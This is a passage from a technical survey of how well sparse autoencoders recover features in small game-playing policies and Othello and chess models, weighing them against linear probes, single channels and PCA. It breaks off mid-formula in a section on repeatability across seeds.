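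An untrained network's activations can have sparse structure. Heap and colleagues give a toy example in which three sparse signals, mixed into two dimensions, pass through a small network with random weights. They use it to illustrate how such a network can largely preserve the structure of its input. So an autoencoder could find clean latents even in an untrained network.

Latents therefore need the same baselines as probes. For the raw-observation baseline, a researcher can train a linear probe to predict each latent's strength from the observation. If the probe succeeds, the latent may only copy the input. If it fails, the latent is more likely to be something the network computed, but the researcher still needs to compare it with an untrained network.

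### Naming the latents brings back a list

*Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts. It distinguishes features, which are numbers, from concepts, which are characteristics that an input may have. Training an autoencoder produces only the features, so someone still has to match them to concepts.

One way to interpret a latent is to look at examples that activate it. Tan and colleagues summarised individual latents by the 64 decisions on which each was most active. This method can produce a description that is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "stop" fits every example of the feature, but it also covers many sentences where the feature is inactive. Similarly, a Sokoban latent for boxes against a wall could get the label "box".

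The other way is to score latents against a list of concepts. For each property on their list, Karvonen and colleagues tried every latent at ten thresholds and kept the best F1 score. They acknowledge that the result depends on the researchers' preconceptions. With 512 latents, the method picks the best of 5,120 classifiers for each property. Some will score well by luck, so the winner needs to be tested on new episodes. Taufeeque and colleagues used a list that included targets, solved and unsolved boxes, and the next move. For some concepts they accepted a match shifted by one square, which allows for the way the network stores information but also gives each latent more chances to match. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) instead takes its list from events in the policy's recorded behaviour.

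A list of targets limits a sparse autoencoder less than it limits a set of probes. If the list leaves out a feature, the autoencoder's dictionary may still contain a latent whose activity nothing on the list explains, and a researcher can investigate it. Probes trained only on the listed targets give no clue that a feature is missing. This helps only if someone examines the unexplained latents.

### Single channels and principal components

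The simplest alternative to an autoencoder is to look at each channel's map of the board, which requires no training and gives the same result every time. It is a strong one in a network like DRC because an LSTM multiplies each coordinate of its memory by a separate gate, so the network can keep or erase a feature more easily if the feature has its own channel. In FAR.AI's network, single channels matched the concepts at least about as well as the autoencoder's latents did. Looking at single channels fails when features lie at 45° to the channels, a case that an autoencoder can handle.

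Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It needs no sparsity setting and can be computed directly. But it can't return more directions than there are coordinates, so it can't recover the three directions in the triangle example. PCA can also fail without superposition. If two independent features lie at right angles and have equal variance, every direction in their plane has the same variance, so PCA can't identify the right pair. A sparse autoencoder can use the fact that the two features are rarely present together to help identify them.

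PCA also provides a baseline for explained variance. An autoencoder with k = 8 can use a different set of eight latents for each square, while PCA uses the same eight components for all of them. If eight principal components already explain 90% of the variance in a 32-channel layer, then an autoencoder reaching 90% with k = 8 is not evidence of sparse features.

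## What have sparse autoencoders found in small policy networks?

Before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on policies, researchers split activations into parts using simpler methods that don't need labels. *Understanding RL Vision* applied non-negative matrix factorisation to a network that plays the video game CoinRun. This method approximates activations as sums of a few non-negative components. Some of the components detected objects in the game.

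Sparse autoencoder studies of small policies began to appear in 2024, and there are still only a few. Most describe some latents that look meaningful, but two studies that compared latents with the network's own channels suggest that researchers did not need an autoencoder to find such features.

### Latents that repeat the network's channels

For FAR.AI's Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues scored latents, single channels and linear probes on the same labels. Their search for single-square autoencoders allowed 60 combinations of k, dictionary size and learning rate for each of the three layers. From the autoencoders they kept, they scored seven latents in the last layer, six of which appear here with their F1 scores in per cent:

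| Feature | Best channel | Latent | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target square | 97.8 | 98.0 | – |
| Unsolved target or box | 92.8 | 90.7 | – |
| Solved target | 93.0 | 91.6 | – |
| Next move is down | 88.7 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Next move is left | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |

The latents scored an average of 5.9 points below the channels across all four moves, with the latent for "up" scoring 84.1. Every interpretable latent that Taufeeque and colleagues identified already existed as a single channel. The probe could combine all the channels, but it scored at most half a point higher than the best channel for left and right, and about three points higher for down.

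The latents did worse than the channels mainly on recall. The latent for "left" had higher precision than the channel (96.1% against 85.5%) but lower recall (63.2% against 84.6%). One possible reason is that these autoencoders used a TopK rule with k = 8, which sets a latent to zero wherever eight others are stronger. A stricter threshold on the channel might also have raised its precision and lowered its recall, so the gap for "left" partly reflects each method's threshold. Thresholds don't explain the results for "down" and "right", where the channel had both higher precision and higher recall.

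This result is more convincing because Taufeeque and colleagues picked the autoencoders with the clearest latents from many candidates. That selection should have favoured the autoencoders, but the channels still did about as well or better, without any extra training.

The autoencoder also split one of the network's signed variables into two latents. Channel 7 of the last layer is high on unsolved targets and boxes and low on solved targets. A latent's strength can't be negative, so the autoencoder used one latent for each end of the channel's range. Someone who looked only at the dictionary would count two features instead of one.

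But the seven features are easy ones. A square's colour shows whether it is a target and whether a box is on it, and the other four features concern only the next move. None of the seven describes where a box will go later. Probes can predict that, and the group's later study found single channels that encode planned paths. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an autoencoder adds little when individual channels already represent the features, but it doesn't test whether an autoencoder would have found the plan.

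The post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarizes a University of Cape Town master's thesis, describes a similar outcome in Heist, a maze game from the Procgen collection. The agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens the matching locks and then walks to a gem. Its network has five convolutional layers, and the same channels respond to all three keys and the gem, at different average levels.

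These channels might hold several features in superposition, in which case an autoencoder should give each object its own latent. The researchers tested this by training five autoencoders on each of two layers, with four latents per channel and an L1 penalty. The autoencoders explained nearly 100% of the variance. The agent's performance was 99.6% of the original when reconstructions replaced the activations of one layer, and 102% for the other. But the latents showed the same shifts in level as the channels. Forcing a single latent to a chosen value at one location could redirect the agent towards different objects, depending on the value. Most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary play.

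The post concludes that channel sharing is a real property of the network. That may be right, but the autoencoders are weak evidence for it. An autoencoder can copy the layer exactly with two latents per channel, one for positive values and one for negative. With four latents per channel and a mild sparsity penalty, it could nearly copy the layer, and its latents would then resemble the channels whatever the network represented. The number of latents active at each location would help rule this out, but the post doesn't report it.

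Sparse autoencoders are also poorly suited to this kind of code. Suppose the network represents the blue key with strength 1 and the green key with strength 3 along the same activation direction. One latent can reconstruct both, and adding a second with the same direction would not lower the reconstruction error or the L1 penalty, so training does not favor separate latents for the two keys. Linear probes on one of the two layers nevertheless identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy. The remaining keys are visible on the screen, so that figure would need to be compared with the accuracy of a probe on the raw observations. The researchers found the code by plotting each channel's average activation over whole episodes.

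Autoencoders find dedicated latents in some maze solvers. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) looked for latents that represent individual connections between squares. Comparing mazes with and without a connection identified these latents only some of the time, because many latents were active together. The researchers therefore trained decision trees to pick out the relevant ones. One of their transformers had a single latent for each connection.

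### Naming latents from their strongest examples

The Sokoban study had labels to score its results against. The relevant concepts are harder to list in an Atari game, and researchers have mostly looked at the frames on which a latent activates most strongly. DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* (2024) did this for a deep Q-network that plays Ms. Pacman. A deep Q-network estimates the future reward of each action, here nine joystick positions, and takes the action with the highest estimate. This one had fewer than 880,000 parameters and no memory, and averaged 2,227 points per game.

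The autoencoder took the 512 activations of the last hidden layer as input and had 2,048 latents, 50 of which could be active at once. It was trained on data from 20,000 games played by the finished network. In a quarter of decisions, the game repeated the previous action instead of following the network, which added some variety.

Because the latents feed directly into the output layer, their effect on the action values is easy to compute. If W is the output layer's weight matrix, removing latent i, with strength zᵢ and direction dᵢ, changes the values by

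−zᵢWdᵢ

Each latent affects the action values in a fixed pattern, and only the size of the effect varies. Latent 55, for example, is active on 1.05% of frames, typically when the player is moving left along the bottom of the screen. It raises the values of going up and of continuing left, and lowers the value of turning back. DuPlessie counts a latent as interpretable when its effect on the action values makes sense for the frames that activate it, as it does here. This test is stricter than looking at the frames alone, but it still depends on one person's judgement.

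About 80% of the 2,048 latents were never active in 1,000 test games. With 50 active latents per frame, the average latent would be active on 50/2,048 = 2.4% of frames if all of them were in use, but with only about 410 in use, the average rises to 12%. DuPlessie considers latents that are active on more than about 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable. The average for the latents in use is above that threshold, although many individual latents were sparser.

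The follow-up, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (2026), describes two more latents. Latent 748, active on 8% of frames, is strongest when the player leaves the bottom-right corner after taking a power-up there, and it discourages moving down or right. Latent 63 is active on 0.56% of frames, in two unrelated situations. In the more common one, it encourages moving up and right towards a power-up. In the other, it encourages moving right and weakly discourages moving up, which may help the player catch a ghost. The effect of latent 63 must also depend on the other activations, because a latent that fed straight into the action values could not encourage moving up in one situation and discourage it in the other.

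DuPlessie calls latent 63 a failure of the autoencoder and finds it puzzling, since the dictionary had so many unused latents that could have separated the two situations. But training can't put dead latents to use, because under the TopK rule a latent that never ranks in the top 50 contributes nothing to the reconstruction and gets no gradient from it. The autoencoder that DuPlessie describes also lacks Gao and colleagues' measures for preventing dead latents.

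Chess gives a less encouraging example of naming latents by inspection. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, studied Leela, which is a far stronger player than the other policies here. Poupart wanted latents that reveal what distinguishes a good plan from a bad one. The training data paired positions reached by good continuations with positions reached by worse ones from the same starting position. One set of latents, c, was meant to hold what the two positions share, and the other, d, what distinguishes them. An extra loss enforced the division:

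‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The superscripts + and − mark the good and the worse continuation. The first term penalises differences in the shared latents between the two positions. The second multiplies the strengths entry by entry (⊙), so it penalises distinguishing latents that are active in both positions.

The dictionary had 2,048 latents for activations with 256 coordinates. On average 73 latents were active, which isn't very sparse, and R² was 0.81. The 73 largest principal components would have been a useful comparison. Of the latents, 153 were active less than 0.1% of the time and 177 more than 10% of the time.

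Poupart shows two latents that seem to respond to the protection of pieces and to threats involving a rook, and states that these were hand-picked. Among the unwanted latents, one mostly responded to the corner square a1, and some acted as lookup tables for particular sequences of moves. The work also had little success with its main aim. Although part of the training loss rewarded the d latents for distinguishing good continuations from worse ones, a linear probe that used all the latents to do this had a precision of only 0.584 and a recall of 0.571. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both measures when there are equal numbers of good and worse continuations.

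### Dead latents and playing strength

DuPlessie's follow-up covers 24 networks trained on Ms. Pacman, with one autoencoder per network. The networks' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. In each autoencoder, roughly 70–85% of the latents were dead over 2,500 games, and 17 of the 24 autoencoders had fewer live latents than the layer had neurons. The highest-scoring networks tended to have a moderate number of live latents, while the weakest had either few or many.

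A quadratic curve fitted to these 24 points has an R² of 0.332 (0.268 after adjusting for the number of fitted terms) and a p-value of 0.0146. The adjusted R² means that knowing the number of live latents reduces the typical error in predicting a network's score by about 14%. DuPlessie suggests the autoencoders may be capturing the "true" number of features the game requires.

That reading is hard to support. Gao and colleagues saw similar death rates on language models before they added those measures, so the training method alone can produce them. Each network also had only one autoencoder, so we can't tell how much the count would change if a second were trained on the same network.

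The games could produce part of the link. Each autoencoder learned from its own network's games, and a weak player that dies early sees fewer situations, which would leave fewer latents in use. This would explain the weak networks with few live latents, but not those with many. Training several autoencoders per network, all on the same set of frames, would separate the effect of the games from that of the networks. Although the title uses the word "predict", the curve was fitted to the same 24 networks it describes, and nobody has yet used it to forecast the scores of new ones.

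A study of two other games shows how much results can vary between networks. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) trained small policies with two hidden layers of 128 neurons to play a bargaining game and Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. They studied how the output layer, which amplifies some activation directions more than others, affects what an autoencoder learns. If the output layer multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the action scores is penalized 10,000 times as much for an error along the first direction as for an equal error along the second, so it concentrates on the first.

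Xiao and Wilson compared autoencoders trained on the action scores with autoencoders trained after removing this amplification. Both kinds had 192 latents, with eight active, and received the same information about the next action. Removing the amplification raised the average explained variance of the action scores from 0.880 to 0.914 in bargaining and from 0.765 to 0.864 in Goofspiel. The changes for the three Goofspiel networks were −0.005, +0.109 and +0.191, so a study of a single network could have found no benefit or a large one. Xiao and Wilson measured reconstruction and steering but did not try to interpret individual latents.

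### A dictionary trained partly on actions

The rule-learning study by Tan and colleagues has the most explicit measure of how well latents cover a set of concepts. Their agent sees nine objects and sorts them into four buckets. One of two hidden rules applies in each episode, and both depend only on shape:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
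| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The rules map every shape differently, so one attempt shows which rule applies. The agent usually tries one rule first and switches if the game rejects the move. Its network is a six-layer transformer trained first to imitate successful moves from a script and then with rewards.

For each latent j and concept c, such as "the agent chose bucket 2", Tan and colleagues computed the latent's precision, P(c | zⱼ > 0). They then grouped all latents whose precision for c reached a threshold τ. The group's recall is the share of decisions with concept c on which at least one of its latents is active. Finally, they averaged recall over thresholds from 0.30 to 0.98:

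| Concepts | Average recall | Recall at τ = 0.8 | Group precision at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |

A group can be much less precise than its members. Suppose ten latents are all active on the same 80 decisions with the concept, and each is also active on 20 decisions without it, with no overlap between latents. Each latent is 80% precise, but the group is active on 80 decisions with the concept and 200 without it, so its precision is 29%. The bucket groups have this problem to a lesser degree. If the agent uses each bucket a quarter of the time, a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.513 mean that a bucket's group is also active on nearly a third of the decisions that involve other buckets.

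A very large dictionary also makes high recall easier to reach. Tan and colleagues describe a latent numbered 8,720, so their dictionary has at least 34 latents per coordinate. A latent that is active on only one decision is 100% precise for everything true of that decision. If every decision had its own latent, recall would be perfect for any concept, even random labels, unless the researcher chose the latents on one set of decisions and scored them on another. The low precision of the bucket groups shows that this dictionary isn't simply a lookup table. Scoring random labels in the same way would show how much of the recall comes from the dictionary's size.

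The extra loss term for predicting action scores, α‖G(z) − ℓ‖² with α = 0.1, in effect trains the linear layer G as a probe for the scores ℓ and uses its errors to adjust the dictionary. The chosen bucket follows directly from the action scores, so the autoencoder was partly supervised on the concept that it later recovered perfectly. Recall was lower for shapes, which the scores don't specify because the policy chooses an object by its coordinates. The bucket could still be easier to recover than shapes without the extra term, because the network's next output is usually easy to find in its activations. Training a second autoencoder with α = 0 would show how much the term contributed.

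The eight scored concepts do not include the hidden rule, the one thing the agent has to infer. The evidence that the network represents this rule comes from individual latents. One is active at the start of episodes when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. This activity is consistent with the agent testing rule 2, but equally consistent with the latent representing only "first move, circle, bucket 1". A latent for the rule itself would stay active across all four shapes while the agent follows that rule.

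Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the two rules are closely related, that the evidence from individual episodes is qualitative, and that combining latents into groups can hide redundancy. They restrict their conclusion to this two-rule setting.

Xiao and Wilson's dictionaries are not purely unsupervised either. Each contains one direction per action, fixed in advance, and training determines only the other directions.

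### How the studies compare

The table covers the studies of policies described above but leaves out the maze-solving transformers and recent work on much larger robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), for example, trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on activations from 500 robot episodes to look for signs of success and failure. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* cautions that such policies need not form clean abstractions, so researchers shouldn't expect perfectly separated latents.

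| Study | Networks and autoencoders | Untrained-network baseline | Probe baseline | Intervention using latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | One network, autoencoders selected from a search | No | Yes, for next moves | No |
| *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, Heist | One network, five autoencoders per layer | No | Probes on the layers, not scored against latents | Yes, single latents set to chosen values |
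| DuPlessie, Ms. Pacman | One network in 2024, 24 in 2026, one autoencoder each | No | No | Yes, effect of removing a latent on action values |
| Poupart, chess | One main network and autoencoder | No | No, only a probe on the latents | No |
| Tan and colleagues, hidden rules | One network, one autoencoder | No | No | No |
| Xiao and Wilson, bargaining and Goofspiel | Three networks per game | No | No | Yes, compared with random dictionaries |

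The lack of an untrained-network baseline matters most for latents that describe something visible, such as a target square or Ms. Pacman's position, because random layers pass that information on. Latents for the policy's own actions need the baseline too. An untrained network also computes its actions from its activations, so an autoencoder trained with Tan and colleagues' extra loss could well find latents for those arbitrary actions.

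## How do sparse autoencoders compare with probes when the right answer is known?

In the policy studies, nobody could tell how many features the autoencoder had missed, because nobody knew how many the network contained. This is easier to judge in models that predict board-game moves. The rules determine the true board after every move, and linear probes can read nearly all of it from the activations, so researchers can measure how much of the board the autoencoder's features capture.

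These models are small language models trained to predict the next move from a list of previous moves, without any reward. The standard Othello model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, which followed the rules but didn't demonstrate good play. A chess model with the same architecture learned from 16 million human games.

### What the probes establish

The Othello model has eight layers with 512 coordinates each. A probe classifies each of the 64 squares as empty, "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) reached 99.4% accuracy with linear probes on one of the later layers.

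Much of that accuracy is easy to get, because the list of moves shows where each disc was placed. Captures are harder to track because they change the colour of discs already on the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear classifier given the placements but not the captures is 80% accurate. Only the other 20 points require the model to have worked out the captures, and Cao and colleagues' probes get nearly all of those points.

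*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model stores the board a second time elsewhere in the same layer. New probes trained after removing the original probes' directions from the activations were 33% accurate, down from 99.4%, which suggests there is no second copy. The 33% is oddly low, since always answering "empty" would be right about half the time over a whole game.

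### The first counts

In an early test in 2024, researchers trained an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on an Othello model. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states, which gives 192 board features. For each feature, the researchers looked for a latent with an AUROC above 0.9, meaning that it ranks a position with the feature above a position without it more than 90% of the time.

Linear probes passed this test for 180 of the 192 features, and the autoencoder's latents passed it for 9. All nine showed whether a square was empty, which requires no knowledge of captures. After the researchers gave the encoder and decoder separate weights and tried earlier layers, the best autoencoder found 33 features. A follow-up study compared other ways of enforcing sparsity. Its best autoencoder found 45 features, while its autoencoder with the usual L1 penalty found 29.

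An AUROC of 0.9 is a fairly lenient standard. If a latent's activations form two bell curves of equal width, one for positions with the feature and one for positions without it, a threshold midway between them still misclassifies 18% of each group at that AUROC. However, the Othello model in these tests was weak. About 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for the original model, and its probes misclassified 10% of squares. Some features may therefore be missing because the model was poorly trained.

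### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark used the better-trained Othello model and the chess model, with more than 500 autoencoders for each game. One of its two scores, coverage, takes the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each board feature and averages these over all features. A coverage of 1 would mean that every feature has its own perfect latent.

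Board reconstruction lets several latents share a feature. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues found all the latents that were at least 95% precise for a feature, such as "white knight on f3". On another 1,000 games, they predicted that the feature was present whenever any of those latents was active, and computed the F1 of the resulting board. The best scores for the positions of pieces were:

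| Game and score | Sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An appendix to the same paper gives lower best scores for chess pieces, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, so the chess figures in the table may be too high. Autoencoders trained on a chess model with random weights had a reconstruction score of 0.01.

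Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because many latents respond to a combination of pieces. Suppose a knight on f3 occurs in ten equally common configurations, and each configuration has its own latent. Every latent is perfectly precise but detects only a tenth of the cases, so its F1 is

2 × 1 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.18

Together, the ten latents detect every case with no false positives, giving an F1 of 1. So the dictionary contains full information about the knight, but no single latent that a researcher could label "knight on f3".

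The benchmark also includes properties that matter for choosing a chess move:

| Property | Linear probe | Reconstruction | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Squares the player can move to | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
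| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Low scores for forks and pins are weak evidence against the autoencoders, because the probes do badly on them too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that low coverage is hard to interpret until someone checks that the model represents the property at all. The autoencoders' failure on "the player can give check" is clearer, because a linear probe finds that property easily.

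High scores can also be misleading. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, so a latent for "in check" may only reflect that symbol in the input. Coverage for "can give check" was 0.54 on the trained model and 0.52 on the random-weight model. A latent that is always active has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) for a property present in a share p of positions, or 0.52 when p is 35%.

Pieces that have not moved cause a similar problem, because the model can predict their squares from how early in the game it is. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left out pieces on their starting squares. Including these pieces raised the reconstruction score of a first-layer autoencoder from 0.01 to 0.52, although probes find very little information about the board in that layer.

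Autoencoders are usually judged on sparsity and on how well they preserve the model's predictions. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on both measures, but the larger ones had higher coverage and better board reconstruction.

### Newer autoencoders

Better training methods have not clearly closed the gap between sparse autoencoders and probes. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a design that trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The design's best scores on the board-game benchmark were similar to those of four older designs.

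Cao and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs on Othello, each with 8,192 latents and roughly 220 active at a time. Board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. This may be consistent with the Matryoshka result, which compared each design at its best setting. In that comparison, most designs did best with fewer than 150 active latents, so fixing the number near 220 may have put some of Cao and colleagues' autoencoders far from their best. For anyone training a single autoencoder, the choice of settings could matter more than the design.

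Some researchers now use labelled features to choose the autoencoder. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies a model that predicts human chess moves at different skill levels. Reconstruction error alone does not show whether an autoencoder captures chess structure, so the study tracked how well single latents detected 93 chess concepts. Because those concepts helped choose the autoencoder, a high score on them is not independent evidence for it, but the study used a separate set of concepts for its main analysis.

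In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) measured how many autoencoder latents correspond to known properties of the game. The model played on a 6 × 6 board, and linear probes did best on its fifth layer, where they were 98.0% accurate. Zhang trained an autoencoder on each of the six layers, then fitted decision trees to predict when each latent was active from about 700 yes-or-no properties of the game. The share of latents that a tree explained almost perfectly, with an F1 above 0.99, fell from 35.8% in the first layer to 6.8% in the last. It was 10.2% in the fifth layer.

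A latent without a good explanation might be a real feature missing from the list or an arbitrary product of training. Zhang classed 20% of the latents as not captured by the listed properties. That figure depends on the scoring, because about 70% of the latents have trees with an F1 above 0.90 in one of the thesis's analyses, but only half do in another.

Zhang attributes the unexplained latents to the model's own representations because replacing activations with reconstructions barely changed how often the model predicted legal moves. This result doesn't justify that conclusion. Zhang trained the autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions, without a separate objective for reconstructing the activations, so they could discard or rearrange anything that later layers don't need. The last layer's autoencoder also used an average of 256 active latents to represent an activation with only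 128 coordinates, so its description was hardly sparse.

### Adding latents to ordinary probes

Even if no single latent matches a feature, a probe trained on latents might do better than one trained on activations. If a few latents capture the right concepts, such a probe should need fewer examples and be less affected by noise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets to test this on language models. One task was to predict whether a headline made the front page.

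For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. To measure what latents add, they picked the method with the best validation score, once with the latent-based probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores of the two picks.

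With plenty of balanced data, the researcher chose a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | Result with latents |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
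| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Test examples differ in kind from training examples, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. On one of the shifted datasets, where the researchers had translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

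Kantamneni and colleagues also found that an apparent success for sparse autoencoders depended on a weak baseline. When they summarised each latent over a whole text instead of reading it only at the last word, probes on the latents beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% after they gave the ordinary probes a comparable way to use the whole text.

One result did favour the latents. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a single latent identified mislabelled sentences better than logistic regression did, although logistic regression could also reveal that the dataset contained labelling errors.

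### Is detection the wrong test?

*Position* argues that sparse autoencoders are mainly useful for discovering concepts, and that these negative results do not count against that use. When a researcher has already named a concept and wants to detect it, a probe can learn directly from labels. When the researcher does not know which concept to name, an autoencoder can produce a list of candidates, and a person can check the promising ones with ordinary labels. In one of the paper's examples, researchers used latents to generate hypotheses about which news headlines attract readers, and obtained more statistically significant hypotheses than with methods that did not use an autoencoder.

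The paper argues that detection should favour probes on the activations because a reconstruction contains less information than the original. This reason is incomplete, because information may be easier for a simple method to use in another form. For example, Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal Othello moves without training on labelled violations. They measured how far the activations move from one turn to the next and looked for a change at the suspicious move. The AUROC was 0.68 on the original activations and 0.75 on the latents of their best autoencoder, although the latents contain no extra information. Choosing the best of eight autoencoders may account for some of the gain. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 0.94 on its own test set.

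The distinction between detection and discovery explains Kantamneni and colleagues' result well, because losing to a probe on a listed concept is little evidence about whether an autoencoder can help find new ones. But it doesn't account for the board-game results. Those measure coverage, which is whether the dictionary has an entry for a feature that we know the model represents, and a latent doesn't have to beat a probe to count. The autoencoder trains without labels, so a feature on the researchers' list is no easier for it to find than one nobody has thought of. The share of known features it recovers is therefore a rough estimate of the share of unknown features it would recover. In the early Othello tests, it recovered between 5% and 25% of the known features.

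This estimate assumes that the known features resemble the unknown ones, and board squares may be unusually hard to find. A typical Othello position has about 30 discs, so a dictionary with one latent per disc would need about 30 active latents for the discs alone. Fewer would be needed if some latents covered common groups of discs. In the first Othello test, one latent responded to a row of five white discs, an understandable pattern that the list of squares did not include.

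The board features also share structure that an autoencoder cannot express. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) builds the direction for "my disc on this square" from one vector for the square and another for the disc's owner. Cao and colleagues trained a probe of this kind that was 99.2% accurate with 58% of the parameters of the ordinary probe. A sparse autoencoder has to learn a separate vector for every combination, so it may be wrong to expect one latent per square and colour.

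The high reconstruction scores suggest that autoencoders lose less information about the board than the coverage scores imply. But the reconstruction rule uses labelled boards to group latents that belong together. Someone who did not already know that individual squares mattered would see thousands of latents for different configurations and have to work out what they had in common. Coverage is therefore the more relevant score for discovering features, even though it is too strict about what counts as one.

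### What carries over to small policies

Researchers can run the same kind of test on policies in simulated games, because the simulator provides the true state and a finished episode shows what the agent went on to do. They can first check which features a linear probe finds, then measure how many of those also have a good sparse autoencoder latent. Taufeeque and colleagues compared latents with single channels and probes in this way on Sokoban, but only for seven easy features.

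Testing a Sokoban network requires different features, though, because the network receives the board at every step and a latent for a box may only repeat the input. The Othello model never receives the board, so a latent for a disc's colour reflects something the model computed. The closest equivalent in Sokoban is something the policy must work out, such as the direction in which each box will next leave its square. Bush and colleagues used probes to find this information in their network, so it would be a good test of whether an autoencoder can find a plan without labels.

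The percentages from Othello and chess are poor estimates for such a test. A network like DRC has a separate activation for each square, so it doesn't have to represent dozens of discs in one vector. Its 32 channels per layer may also hold fewer overlapping features than 512 coordinates shared by a whole board. Both differences should make features easier for an autoencoder to find, but they also make the same features easier to find by looking at single channels. Training by reward could also produce features that a model of random Othello games doesn't need, such as an estimate of future reward or a preference between two goals. The board-game results don't measure how well an autoencoder would recover those.

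## Do sparse autoencoder features recur across seeds and vanish in untrained networks?

Measuring coverage requires a list of the features a network represents, which doesn't exist for most policies. Researchers can repeat the analysis without such a list. If a policy learned a feature during training, a latent for it should reappear when the analysis is repeated with a different seed, and should not appear when it is run on an untrained network.

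Three different experiments go by the name of repeatability:

- Training a second autoencoder on the same activations, from a new seed, shows whether the activations determine a latent or whether it depends on the autoencoder's random start.
- Training a second policy on the same task, with its own autoencoder, shows whether the task tends to produce the feature or whether one policy happened to learn it.
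- Training an autoencoder on a policy with random weights shows whether the feature depends on training at all.

A latent can pass one test and fail another. For example, a latent for "there is a box on this square" might recur in every autoencoder and every policy but also appear in the untrained network, because the box is in the observation.

Nearly all the evidence comes from language models, and the seed studies below change only the autoencoder's seed. The policy studies described earlier can't provide the missing evidence, because several used one autoencoder per network and none included an untrained network.

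### Matching two dictionaries

The order of an autoencoder's latents is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 12 in another. Researchers therefore compare the latents' activation directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count latent i as recurring if the other dictionary contains any vector d′ⱼ with

cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ) ≥ 0.7

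Paulo and Belrose (2025) use a stricter rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They pair the latents of two autoencoders one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the decoder vectors and once for the encoder vectors. A latent counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

The three latents in the earlier triangle example have vectors at 0°, 120° and 240°. If a second autoencoder learns vectors at 10°, 60° and 230°, the original latents' best cosines with the new vectors are 0.98, 0.50 and 0.98, so two of the three recur.

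That result means little, because matches are easy to get in two dimensions. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows angles up to 45.6°. If the second autoencoder had learned the same triangle turned by a random angle, all three latents would match 76% of the time. Four latents at right angles, as for a heading stored as cosine and sine, would all match under any rotation, because every direction in the plane is within 45° of one of them.

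Chance matches become rarer as dimensions are added. The cosine t between two random directions in n dimensions has a density proportional to

(1 − t²)^((n − 3)/2)

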